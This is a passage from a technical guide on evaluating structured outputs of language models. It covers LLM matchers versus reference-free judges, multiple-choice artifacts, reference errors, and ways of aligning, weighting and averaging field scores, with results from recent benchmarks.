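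## Using a language model to compare answers

A language model can also make the whole comparison. The evaluator gives it the question, the reference answer and the answer being tested, and asks whether the two answers mean the same thing. A model used this way is a *matcher*. A *judge without a reference* receives only the question and the answer, so it has to decide from its own knowledge whether the answer is correct. Papers often call both "LLM judges", although the two make different mistakes.

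### What a matcher receives and returns

Of the Norvane fields, only "reason" needs a matcher. For the reworded answer, the matcher's input might be:

```text
Question: How did Norvane Tools' revenue change in the second quarter of
2026, compared with the quarter before, and why?
Field: reason
Reference: It raised the price of its cordless drills.
Answer: It had started charging more for its battery-powered drills.
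Rules: Accept other wordings and extra detail. Reject an answer that leaves
out the price rise or the product, contradicts the reference, or lists
several reasons as alternatives.
```

The evaluator can ask for the verdict as a small JSON object:

```json
{
  "explanation": "Charging more is a price rise, and battery-powered drills are cordless.",
  "match": true
}
```

The explanation comes first so that it can influence the verdict, but this may not make the verdict more accurate. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 matchers were no more accurate when they reasoned before deciding.

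An explanation can still help a person find mistakes, but it can also be false. Badshah and Sajjad describe a question asking which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. The reference was "Hermann Müller", and the model also answered Müller. Mistral 7B rejected the answer, claiming that Müller was the chancellor and that the foreign minister who signed was Gustav Stresemann.

The rules given to the matcher settle many borderline cases. Chandak and colleagues told their matchers to accept an answer only if it covered everything in the reference. The answer could be more specific, so "Labrador" would match "dog", and numbers had to be within 1%. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used a looser rule, in which GPT-4o was told to accept a reply if any part of it agreed with the reference but reject one that contradicted it. These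 instructions conflict when a model hedges. If it writes that Norvane "either raised or lowered its prices", one part agrees with the reference and another contradicts it.

Two of the researchers behind that looser rule graded 235 replies by the same criteria, and their verdicts agreed strongly with GPT-4o's. This shows that GPT-4o applied the criteria much as people did. It doesn't show that the criteria are strict enough, because people and models following the same lenient rule will also agree on the wrong answers it accepts.

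Chandak and colleagues warn that a model could exploit a matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once, though they did not test this. Some matchers also accept answers with no content. Ordinary code should therefore reject blank replies before they reach the matcher, and the matching rules should cover answers that list alternatives.

### Why matching is easier than judging

A language model that judges an answer without a reference almost has to solve the problem itself, while one that matches the answer to a reference only has to recognize a paraphrase or convert a unit. Matching loses this advantage when a question has many different correct answers. If the task is to name an odd number and the reference is 7, a judge can easily accept 9, but a matcher should reject it because it differs from the reference.

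Chandak and colleagues compared several methods on answers from Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest problems in MATH. They measured agreement with Math-Verify by Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Matcher, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matcher, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judge without a reference, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
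| Model under test marks each option as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The two DeepSeek-V3 results are the most informative because they compare the same model with and without the reference. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did much better than a judge almost 400 times its size. Math-Verify sometimes rejects correct answers, so a pi of 0.97 means close agreement with a good rule-based verifier, which is not quite the same as close agreement with the truth.

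No such verifier exists for answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded about 800 answers each to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond by hand. The answers came from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The comparison used only questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without the multiple-choice options and that had a single correct answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

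The best language models given a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged answers without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest one's errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

The human graders usually lacked the expertise to solve the questions, so they compared the answers with the references, as the matchers did. Their grades therefore show that a recent model can make this comparison as well as a person, but not whether the references are correct. Keeping only questions with one correct answer also removed many questions from law, psychology and history, where matching may be harder.

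### Why multiple choice measures something else

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score because a program only has to compare two letters. But choosing the right option was a poor guide to whether the model could answer the same question without options. The pi of 0.26 reflects this difference, not errors in matching the letters. In 85% of the disagreements, multiple choice counted a question as correct when the free-form answer was wrong.

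The options themselves can give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on new sets of options:

| Benchmark | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

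GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options that took MMLU-Pro from four options per question to ten, and this may have made the correct options easier to spot. In one question about the entropy of a gas, nine options had the unit J/K and the correct one was 0 with no unit. In another question, the correct option was much longer than the rest.

These figures show that the options contain clues, but not that models use them when they can also read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Options can also change how a model chooses its answer. On the entropy question, Gemma-3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K, found no such option and picked the closest one, which was wrong. A model that makes a small calculation error can reach the right option in the same way.

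On the selected GPQA-Diamond questions, scores fell by more than 20 percentage points when models had to answer without multiple-choice options. The models' ranking also changed, with GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moving up and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs moving down.

### A small encoder trained to match

A matcher doesn't have to be able to write text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter encoder on about a million examples, each with a question, a reference, a model's answer and a label saying whether the answer was correct. The encoder reads all three texts together and returns the probability that the answer is correct. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the labels:

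| Task | Patterns and rules | BLEURT | Qwen-3 0.6B | Qwen-3 0.6B, trained | Qwen-3 14B | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 88.7 | 55.5 | 56.9 | 87.5 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 72.3 | 46.5 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| CoQA | 67.0 | 23.5 | 75.2 | 89.8 | 80.9 | 88.2 |
| MATH | 73.3 | 39.5 | 58.7 | 90.5 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 91.6 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 93.5 | 92.5 |

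The encoder roughly matched Qwen-3 14B, a model more than 60 times its size, and took about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. It did well on MMLU-Pro, CoQA and AIME even though its training examples came from other tasks. Leaving a model family out of the training data also made little difference to its accuracy on that family's answers.

BLEURT's results look worse than they should. On CoQA, 23.5% of the answers were wrong and BLEURT matched 23.5% of the labels, the same result as a scorer that rejected every answer. The two figures are almost as close on the other tasks, so BLEURT must have rejected nearly every answer at the cut-off of 0.5. A lower cut-off might have helped BLEURT, whereas the trained encoder's accuracy barely changed over a wide range of cut-offs.

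Only 14.4% of the AIME 2025 answers were correct, so a grader that rejected every answer would reach 85.6% agreement. The trained Qwen-3 0.6B did hardly better.

The trained encoder's success shows that using an encoder doesn't in itself cause BERTScore's problem. BERTScore averages similarity across words, so one wrong word has little effect on the score. The trained encoder processes the two texts together and was trained only on whether its verdict was right, so it can learn to let a single word such as "fell" decide the result. However, the test used ordinary model replies, so it doesn't establish how often the encoder would catch an answer in which just one word was changed to its opposite.

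The encoder's training labels came from another model, Nemotron, which also labelled the test data. If the encoder learned Nemotron's mistakes, the test counted those mistakes as correct. Nemotron's labels rarely differed from people's, so this can't explain most of the encoder's success, but it may have affected the comparison with larger matchers. On SQuAD and CoQA, both small models trained on Nemotron's labels beat Qwen-3 14B. They may have become better at matching or learned how strictly Nemotron treats extra words.

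### Incomplete references

A matcher can only be as good as its reference. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested scorers on 998 answers from the dataset used in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. Two people checked 400 of these by looking up the facts themselves, without seeing the references. In the table below, a perfect scorer would get 0 in both columns:

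| Scorer | Average score given to wrong answers | Average score lost by correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Token F1 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Substring matching | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| BEM (trained encoder) | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| *PEDANTS* | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Matcher with yes-or-no verdicts | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The matcher, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rarely accepted a wrong answer but rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. In an earlier set of 624 answers, a matcher rejected 66 correct answers and accepted five wrong ones. It rejected the correct answers mostly because the reference answers were incomplete. Human graders in the study by Chandak and colleagues also relied on reference answers, which helps explain why matchers looked nearly perfect there.

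BEM, which Bulian and colleagues trained on people's judgments of whether two answers are equivalent, was much too lenient. An encoder trained to match answers may still work poorly on new data. BEM was trained on short phrases, while many of the answers here were full sentences.

Feng and colleagues propose FactForm, which combines a matcher with a judge. It accepts any answer that matches the reference. Otherwise, it uses a short note based on Wikipedia, and relies on the model's own knowledge only if the note doesn't settle the question. A separate step writes the note from the question alone, so the answer being scored can't influence it. Compared with the matcher, FactForm cut the loss on correct answers by more than half but gave wrong answers a slightly higher average score. The researchers finalized the method before they collected the test labels.

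### Wrong references

A wrong reference answer can make a model mis-score answers it would otherwise score correctly. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked students' answers to physics questions. Their average error was about 4–12% of the available marks when they were given a correct solution or none, but rose to 29–60% when they were given a deliberately false one. Some correct answers then got almost no marks.

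Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found what looks like the opposite problem. They replaced reference answers with false ones and told 13 matchers to grade by the reference alone. An answer that matched the false reference should then have counted as correct. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the share of verdicts that followed the instructions changed as follows:

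| Matcher | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% to 49.8% | 99.1% to 77.1% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 98.6% to 49.3% | 91.7% to 72.6% |
| Qwen-3 30B with thinking | 99.0% to 85.2% | 99.2% to 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% to 95.3% | 99.4% to 98.1% |

The matchers' most common error was rejecting false answers that agreed with the false reference. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a matcher can reject a true answer because it disagrees with the reference, or a false one because it disagrees with what the matcher learned in training.

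Rejecting a false answer is harmless if the evaluator wants to measure truth. But when the reference is newer than the matcher's knowledge, the matcher may reject an answer that has only recently become correct. Stable, well-known facts caused more problems than fast-changing ones, probably because models learn them more firmly.

A more forceful prompt reduced GPT-4o's loss on the random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. These replacements were often absurd (one named an unrelated person in answer to a question about a goalkeeper), so errors in real references should usually cause smaller losses.

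### Sensitivity to the prompt and the model

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared ways of prompting models to grade open-ended answers. Their graders gave scores from a rubric (a written description of each score) instead of matching answers to a reference, but similar choices arise with matchers. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the scoring scale, measured against human grades:

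| Prompting method | GPT-4.1, student essays | GPT-4.1, harmful requests | GPT-4.1 mini, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| Rubric split into weighted criteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | 21.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Prompt optimized by software | 20.2 | 46.9 | 11.6 |

The plain prompt did best overall. The elaborate methods often made grading worse, and optimizing the prompt with software worked far better for GPT-4.1 mini than for GPT-4.1 when grading replies to harmful requests. Evaluators therefore need to retest a prompt when they switch models.

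Verdicts can change between runs even with the same model and prompt. When Feng and colleagues ran their yes-or-no matcher twice, about one verdict in 55 differed. They also found that 79–89% of the answers a grader declined to judge were correct. Excluding these answers would understate a model's accuracy, and counting them as wrong would understate it further.

Badshah and Sajjad reduce dependence on one matcher by using two and calling a third only if the first two disagree. On Llama-3.1 70B's answers to NQ-Open, single matchers had a chance-corrected agreement with people of 0.74 to 0.83, and the combined method reached 0.93. On TriviaQA, single matchers scored 0.30 to 0.55, below BERTScore's 0.56, and the combined method scored 0.68. Few of the TriviaQA answers were wrong, which can make this measure low even when most verdicts agree.

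### Errors that the grader shares with the model

A third matcher can't help when the first two make the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes overlap more as the models become more capable. In the same paper, nine language models graded free-form answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing reference answers, and they gave higher scores to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

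The link between similarity and score remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. But they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and a model's accuracy on those can differ a lot from its accuracy on free-form answers. Some of the remaining link could therefore reflect real differences in how well the models answered without options.

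A reference answer removes much of this risk because the matcher no longer has to work out the correct answer itself. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign that matchers favored answers they had generated themselves, and three different matchers ranked the models almost identically. A matcher can still accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the model being graded. For example, if both treat revenue and profit as the same thing, the matcher will accept "profit rose" when the reference is "revenue rose".

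### Cost and current practice

Matching usually costs much less than producing the answers. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer replies to multiple-choice questions, often solving the problem before going through the options. Testing 17 models on free-form questions, with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, therefore cost no more than testing them by multiple choice.

The savings over human grading are much larger. Dev and colleagues paid about $0.19 for GPT-4.1 to grade 47 essays in ten seconds. A non-expert took five hours, which cost $300 at $60 an hour, and was slightly less accurate. An evaluator still needs some expert grades to check the model's accuracy.

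*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each final answer with a reference answer or a rubric. The grader follows written rules for option letters, numbers, units of time and questions with several criteria. Before grading, a program removes the tested model's reasoning and gives empty replies a score of 0.

Claude Fable 5.2 then audited the 5,552 replies that Gemini had rejected and flagged 3% as possibly correct. This suggests there were few false rejects, although Claude may share some of Gemini's mistakes. The audit couldn't find false accepts because it covered only rejected replies.

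## Combining field scores into one result

After choosing how to compare each kind of field, the evaluator has to combine the field scores into a result for each answer, and then for the whole test. That means deciding how to pair up items in lists, how to treat missing values and how much each field should count. In one 2026 benchmark, the same model outputs have an accuracy of 4.6% or 72.9%, depending on which fields are included in the average.

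### Writing scoring rules into the schema

Two unrelated benchmarks for extracting data from documents are called *ExtractBench*. In February 2026, the company Contextual AI released the one whose résumé schema every provider rejected. Boyang Zhang and colleagues at the company LlamaIndex published the other in July 2026.

Contextual AI's version puts the scoring rule for each field into the schema itself, under an extra keyword called `evaluation_config`. A rule for the size of Norvane's revenue change might look like this:

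```json
"change_percent": {
  "type": ["number", "null"],
  "minimum": 0,
  "evaluation_config": {
    "metric": "number_tolerance",
    "margin": 0.05,
    "weight": 0.30
  }
}
```

The keyword and the metric's name come from the benchmark, while the margin and weight are made up for this example. Ordinary validators ignore keywords they don't recognize, so one file can work for both validation and scoring. The evaluator should delete the scoring rules from the model's copy, because a tolerance would reveal how rough an answer can be.

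If a field needs a matcher, its rule can include instructions, such as to treat "Inc" and "Incorporated" as the same. An accountant or doctor can then decide what counts as correct without writing code.

Some fields shouldn't count toward the combined score. *SO-Bench* labels every field as exact, fuzzy or ignored. Fuzzy fields hold values that don't appear as text in the image, such as a point on a line chart, so small errors are acceptable. Ignored fields are optional and unrelated to the user's request, such as the style of a screenshot when the user asked about its content. A language model chose the labels from the image, the schema, the request and the reference answer, so the labels don't depend on the answers being scored.

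These comparisons suit the most common types of field:

| Type of field | Example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed option | direction of the change | Exact match |
| Identifier or code | invoice number | Exact match on the string |
| Name | company | Exact match with aliases, or a matcher |
| Count or year | number of shops | Exact match on the number |
| Measured or rounded amount | size of the change | Tolerance |
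| Date | end of the quarter | Exact match after conversion to ISO form |
| Explanation | reason for the change | Matcher |
| List of options | countries with shops | Precision and recall, ignoring order |
| List of records | sales by product and region | Alignment, then a rule for each field |
| Working | the model's reasoning | Ignored |

### From JSON to separate values

With the rules in place, a scoring program can work through these steps:

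1. Parse the output as JSON.
2. Validate it against the schema.
3. Flatten it, so that every value has its own path, such as `sales.0.region` for the region in the first sales record.
4. Align the items in the model's lists with those in the reference.
5. Decide what missing and null values mean.
6. Compare each pair of values with the rule for that field.
7. Multiply each field's score by its weight and add up the results.
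8. Average the scores over all the answers.

Even parsing involves a choice about whether to repair invalid JSON. Models sometimes write a comma after the last item in an object, which JSON doesn't allow. Such commas caused 31 of the 103 invalid outputs in Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, and a program can easily delete them.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 extract 21 fields from each of 536 papers about simulations of COVID-19, and they repaired the outputs. A program fixed brackets, quotation marks and commas, and a smaller model fixed whatever still didn't parse. Every paper then had a valid output. A model that repairs JSON needs the same check as an extractor, to confirm that every value it returns occurs in the original. Repairing outputs makes sense if the finished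 product will repair them too.

Singh and colleagues give zero to outputs that parse but break the schema. They also use a *coverage gate*, which can reduce the value scores when an output's structure differs from the reference. The program calculates F1 between the output's set of paths and the reference's. For questions about text, an F1 below 0.95 sets the value scores to zero. For scanned documents and meeting transcripts, the program multiplies the value scores by (F1 / 0.90)², capped at 1, so an F1 of 0.72 leaves 64% of the score.

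*SO-Bench* reports validity separately and gives credit for correct fields even when the output breaks the schema. Qwen3-VL 32B followed the schema for only 47.7% of the images but still got 59.4% of the fields right. A gate like Singh and colleagues' would have given more than half of its outputs a zero. When the researchers used their score to train a model, they compromised by reducing an output's reward by 20% if it broke the schema and giving it −0.1 if it didn't parse.

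### Aligning lists

Suppose the reference lists 100 sales records and a model leaves out the first but copies the other 99 perfectly. A program that compares records by position will compare the model's first record with the reference's second, and so on, so nearly every record will look wrong. Position should count only when the order is part of the answer, as in a ranking or a sequence of events.

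For other lists, the program has to decide which records belong together. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* does this with the *Hungarian algorithm*, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost of a pair is the number of fields on which the two records differ. In this invented example, each record has a product, a region and a percentage change:

| Reference record | Cost with "drills, Europe, 2%" | Cost with "saws, Europe, 6%" |
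|---|---|---|
| drills, Europe, 6% | 1 | 1 |
| drills, Asia, 2% | 1 | 3 |

A simpler program might pair each reference record, in order, with the first close match. It would pair the European drills with "drills, Europe, 2%", which leaves the Asian drills with "saws, Europe, 6%". The total cost is 4, so two of the six values count as correct. The Hungarian algorithm chooses the opposite pairing, which has a total cost of 2 and four correct values.

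The pairing with the best total score isn't always the most sensible. A person would probably say that the model gave the wrong figure for drills in Europe, left out drills in Asia and invented a record about saws. To get that interpretation, an evaluator can require the product and region to match before pairing two records. This works well when those fields are reliable, but a misspelled product name makes the whole record count as missing.

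Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* has a language model align the records instead. The model returns the matched pairs, the unmatched reference records and the extra records in the output. It can recognize that "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same person, but it can also make mistakes, and its pairings may differ between runs.

After alignment, the program can calculate precision and recall from matching values instead of shared words. If a model copies the first 30 of 100 records perfectly and then stops, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.3 and its F1 is 0.46. Reporting precision and recall separately shows that it stopped early rather than misread the document.

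LlamaIndex found that Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average precision of 83.7% but a recall of only 26.5% on documents of more than 50 pages. Its F1 was 27.9% on these documents and 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages.

A score based only on recall doesn't penalize a model for adding fields that aren't in the reference. *SO-Bench* points out that a model could add many such fields and still do well on the benchmark's metrics.

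### Missing and null values

Evaluators also have to decide whether a missing field counts as a null. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* treats the two as different. It also distinguishes hallucinations from *omissions*, where the model leaves out a value that the document contains. A hallucination can be harder to notice in a database than the gap left by an omission, because the false entry looks like all the others.

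LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* treats a missing field as a null. For a single field, the possible results are:

| Reference | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.0 | correct |
| 4.0 | 3.2 | wrong |
| 4.0 | null or missing | wrong |
| null | null or missing | correct |
| null | 3.2 | wrong |

Giving credit for a correct null rewards a model for leaving a field blank when the document has no answer, but it can also raise scores on mostly empty forms. If 80 of a form's 100 fields are blank, an output of `{}` gets 80% without containing any information. The evaluator can reveal this by reporting accuracy separately for fields with and without a reference value.

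### Choosing weights

Taghavi and Bhavani combine field scores with this formula:

score = *v* × (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ)

Here *v* is 1 if the output is valid and 0 otherwise, each *s* is a field's score between 0 and 1, and the weights *w* add up to 1. For the three answers about Norvane, with perfect extraction and a suitable comparison for each field, the results are:

| Field | Comparison | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Reworded answer | Reversed answer | Wrong-number answer |
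|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| company | exact match | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| direction | exact match | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| change_percent | within 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| period_end | exact match | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| reason | matcher | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score with equal weights** | | | | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Score with unequal weights** | | | | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

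The correct answer now ranks first with either set of weights, because the matcher accepts the reworded reason. The unequal weights give little credit for the company and the quarter, since both are already in the question. A model that copied only those two facts would get 0.40 with equal weights but 0.15 with unequal ones.

Whether a wrong direction is worse than a wrong number depends on how people will use the answers, so no formula can give the right weights. The evaluator should choose the field weights before seeing any results, then check whether other reasonable weights would change the ranking of the models.

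Giving every field equal weight can count one decision twice. Cinar and colleagues used one field to record whether a paper documented its simulation with a standard protocol and another to record the protocol's name. They gave full marks when the model and the human reviewers both left a field empty, so a model that correctly answers "no" and leaves the name blank gets two points for one decision. GPT-5 scored 98.0% on both fields.

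*SO-Bench* counts each nested object as a separate field and marks it correct only if everything inside it is correct. If an address contains a city and a country and the model gets only the country wrong, it scores one out of three for the address, instead of the one out of two it would score if only the city and country counted.

Long lists cause a bigger imbalance. Suppose a document has ten single fields and a table of 1,000 rows with four values each. If every value counts equally, the ten single fields make up only 0.25% of the score, even if they include the customer's name and the total owed. Scoring the table as one field prevents this, but then one value in the table counts for almost nothing.

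### Fields that have to agree

Some fields make sense only together. Taghavi and Bhavani asked models about *covenants*, conditions a borrower must meet, such as keeping debt below a certain share of the value of its properties. The answer had four parts: the type of covenant, the unit, the limit and whether the company had broken it. A model got credit only if all four were right. If each part had been scored separately, an answer that got the type, unit and limit right but wrongly said the company had met the covenant would have received 75%.

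For Norvane, "direction" and "change_percent" together make one claim, that revenue rose 4.0%. Neither wrong answer gets that claim right, so both fall to 0.35 if the two fields share a single score with their combined weight of 0.65.

Whether the reason is correct also depends on the direction. In the reversed answer, the price rise explains a fall in revenue, but the matcher checks only the "reason" field and accepts the reason. If the reason counts only when the direction is right, the reversed answer's score falls to 0.15, the credit for copying the company and the quarter from the question.

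Joint scores can also be too strict. If a model gets each of four fields right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right only 66% of the time. The evaluator should therefore keep the separate field scores as well, to show which field failed. Fields that are useful on their own, such as a company's name and founding year, don't need a joint score.

### Why similarities and matches don't mix

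Averaging works well when all the field scores measure the same thing, such as whether the value is correct, but badly when some of them are similarities. An exact-match score of 0.9 over many answers means that 90% of them were identical to the reference, whereas a cosine similarity of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the answers were correct, or that each one was 90% correct.

Fields with equal weights can therefore affect the combined score by very different amounts. Suppose correct reasons have an average similarity of 0.92 and wrong ones 0.85. If the reason and direction fields each have a weight of 0.20, getting the reason right adds only 0.20 × (0.92 − 0.85) = 0.014 to the score on average, while getting the direction right adds 0.20, about 14 times as much.

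Rescaling the similarities can even change which model wins. Suppose two models have these average scores:

| Model | Direction correct | Similarity of reason | Mean | Similarity after rescaling | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.860 | 0.33 | 0.577 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.855 | 0.40 | 0.600 |

The rescaling is the one used for BERTScore, with a baseline of 0.85. It widens the gap between the two similarities, so model B overtakes model A in the combined score even though the answers haven't changed.

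Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, used the mean of all the field scores as the overall score. They tested 15 models on pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. For free text such as the type of disease, they used the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. Numbers had to match exactly. For fields with fixed options, they used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies for each option. If 95 of 100 reports mention no metastasis, a model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

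On English reports about soft-tissue tumors, the top-ranked model scored 0.90 for the type of disease and 0.88 for whether the tumor was benign or malignant. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the first is a similarity and the second is a balanced accuracy. To make them easier to interpret, the researchers scored human annotators against each other with the same metrics and got 0.89 and 0.85. The model was therefore about as close to the reference as the annotators were to each other, but we can't tell from these scores how many of the disease types were wrong.

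Cinar and colleagues scored free text by dividing the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text. If the reference is "NetLogo", a model that writes "NetLogo or Repast" gets full marks. For fields with several options, they divided the number of shared options by the number of different options across the two answers, so naming one right option and one wrong one gives 0.5. GPT-5 averaged 85.0% on free text and 66.0% on fields with several options. The researchers warn that the two figures aren't comparable, yet their main result for GPT-5, 81.7%, averages both kinds of field.

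The best way to combine scores that have different units is to turn each one into a yes-or-no verdict before averaging. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* counts a field as correct if its score reaches a cut-off, which is 0.7 for a language model's score and 0.8 for edit similarity. The verdict can still be wrong if the comparison behind the score is poor.

Another solution is to combine rankings instead of scores. Spaanderman and colleagues also used the *Kemeny–Young method*, which treats each ranking of the models as a vote and finds the overall order that disagrees with the votes least. Mistral Small came first by this method, while Llama-4 Maverick had the highest average score (0.81, compared with 0.80 for Mistral Small). The difference is too small to show that either model is better. Combining rankings avoids mixing units, but it ignores the size of the gaps between models.

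### Why the benchmarks chose different rules

The five designs differ mainly in how strictly they compare values:

| Design | Text | Numbers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* | Exact match, edit distance or language model | Exact or with a tolerance | A language model aligns the records |
| LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* | Equality after light normalization | Exact | The Hungarian algorithm aligns the records |
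| Singh and colleagues | Exact match, with token F1 reported separately | Exact | Fixed order |
| *SO-Bench* | Exact match or edit distance | Exact or with a tolerance | Exact match by default |
| Spaanderman and colleagues | Embedding similarity | Exact | Each item's most similar counterpart |

Contextual AI chose separate rules because a single rule would treat a harmless difference in a company's name like a wrong account number. Using a language model to score names and free text marks fewer correct answers wrong, but the scores then depend on the model used, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

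LlamaIndex wanted identical outputs to always get the same score, so its scoring rules don't use a language model. Strict equality is fair only if each field has one correct form, so the researchers ran several extraction systems on each schema and looked at where the systems disagreed. If a field had more than one reasonable interpretation, they rewrote its description, for example by specifying a format or where to look in the document. They also recorded alternative answers for some fields and allowed a few exceptions, such as accepting either false or null for a blank checkbox on certain forms. The string "1,000" still doesn't match the number 1000.

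Singh and colleagues chose exact values because software that receives a wrong value usually can't detect the error. They kept lists in order because order matters for the lines of a receipt or the turns in a conversation, for example, but they acknowledge that this is too strict for lists without a natural order. Their rules also reject "First of December" for "December 1st", and an ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:".

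SO-Bench leaves out matching by meaning to keep its scores simple and reproducible. Its error analysis found that models had often given correct answers in different words, which edit distance can't detect.

Spaanderman and colleagues wanted a metric suited to each type of data, but they warn against relying on embeddings when a small change reverses the meaning, as with "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour". They recommend turning such fields into fixed options, which allows an exact comparison.

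Some of these researchers have a commercial interest in the results. LlamaIndex sells LlamaExtract, which came first in the company's own benchmark. That is good reason to treat its product ranking with caution, but anyone can check the scoring rules. Singh and colleagues have email addresses at interfaze.ai, and they tested Interfaze-Beta, a model designed for structured extraction, which came sixth out of 21. Contextual AI tested only models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

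### How the choice of average changes the result

The six models and 35 documents in Contextual AI's test gave 210 outputs and 18,516 field checks. The documents included seven financial reports with a schema of 369 fields. None of the models produced a valid output for any of these reports, so every field in them counted as wrong. The same outputs give very different results depending on the average:

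| What goes into the average | Fields correct |
|---|---|
| All field checks | 4.6% |
| Each of the five document types, counted equally | 21.6% |
| Each document, counted equally | 25.1% |
| All field checks except those for the financial reports | 28.0% |
| Only fields in valid outputs | 72.9% |

The paper reports 4.6%, 28.0% and 72.9%, and the other two figures can be calculated from its counts. The financial reports are a fifth of the documents but 84% of the field checks, which is why the overall figure is so low.

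Most of those failures were about format. Of the 42 outputs for the financial reports, 20 had a misplaced comma and 19 were empty. So the 4.6% is a poor measure of how well the models could read a financial report. Deleting the misplaced commas might have fixed up to 20 of the outputs, though some could still have broken the schema.

The 72.9% accuracy figure leaves out documents for which the models produced no valid output. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on valid outputs, at 80.4%, but produced only 13. Ten were for loan agreements, which had one of the smallest schemas and the highest scores. Over all field checks, GPT-5 got 4.0% right and Gemini 3 Flash got 6.9%. Contextual AI's researchers warn that fixing the format errors wouldn't necessarily raise accuracy on the harder documents to 72.9%.

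Providers' length limits also affect the averages. Anthropic's service rejected all ten loan agreements as too long, so its two models scored zero on them. Average accuracy on the loan agreement fields was 56.3% across all six models, but 84.4% across the four that could process the documents.

These results date from February 2026. LlamaIndex tested newer models in mid-2026, including on 35 documents with schemas of more than 150 fields. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, completed all 35 with an average F1 of 90.3%, and the open-weight Qwen3.6 35B completed them with 87.8%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for any of them. The documents and schemas differed from the earlier ones, so the scores don't directly measure progress, but they show that some models can now handle large schemas.

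LlamaIndex scores each document and averages those scores, so a single huge document can't dominate the result. This matters because one of its documents has 86,242 values, while another has only six.

A model's score can depend heavily on whether the unit is a value or a whole object. In the April 2026 benchmark by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time on questions about text and got 82.5% of the values right, but only 48.6% of its objects were completely correct. Such a gap is normal. If an object has four values, each with an independent 82.5% chance of being right, all four will be right only 46% of the time. The median schema in this part of the benchmark had four fields, although some fields contained several values.

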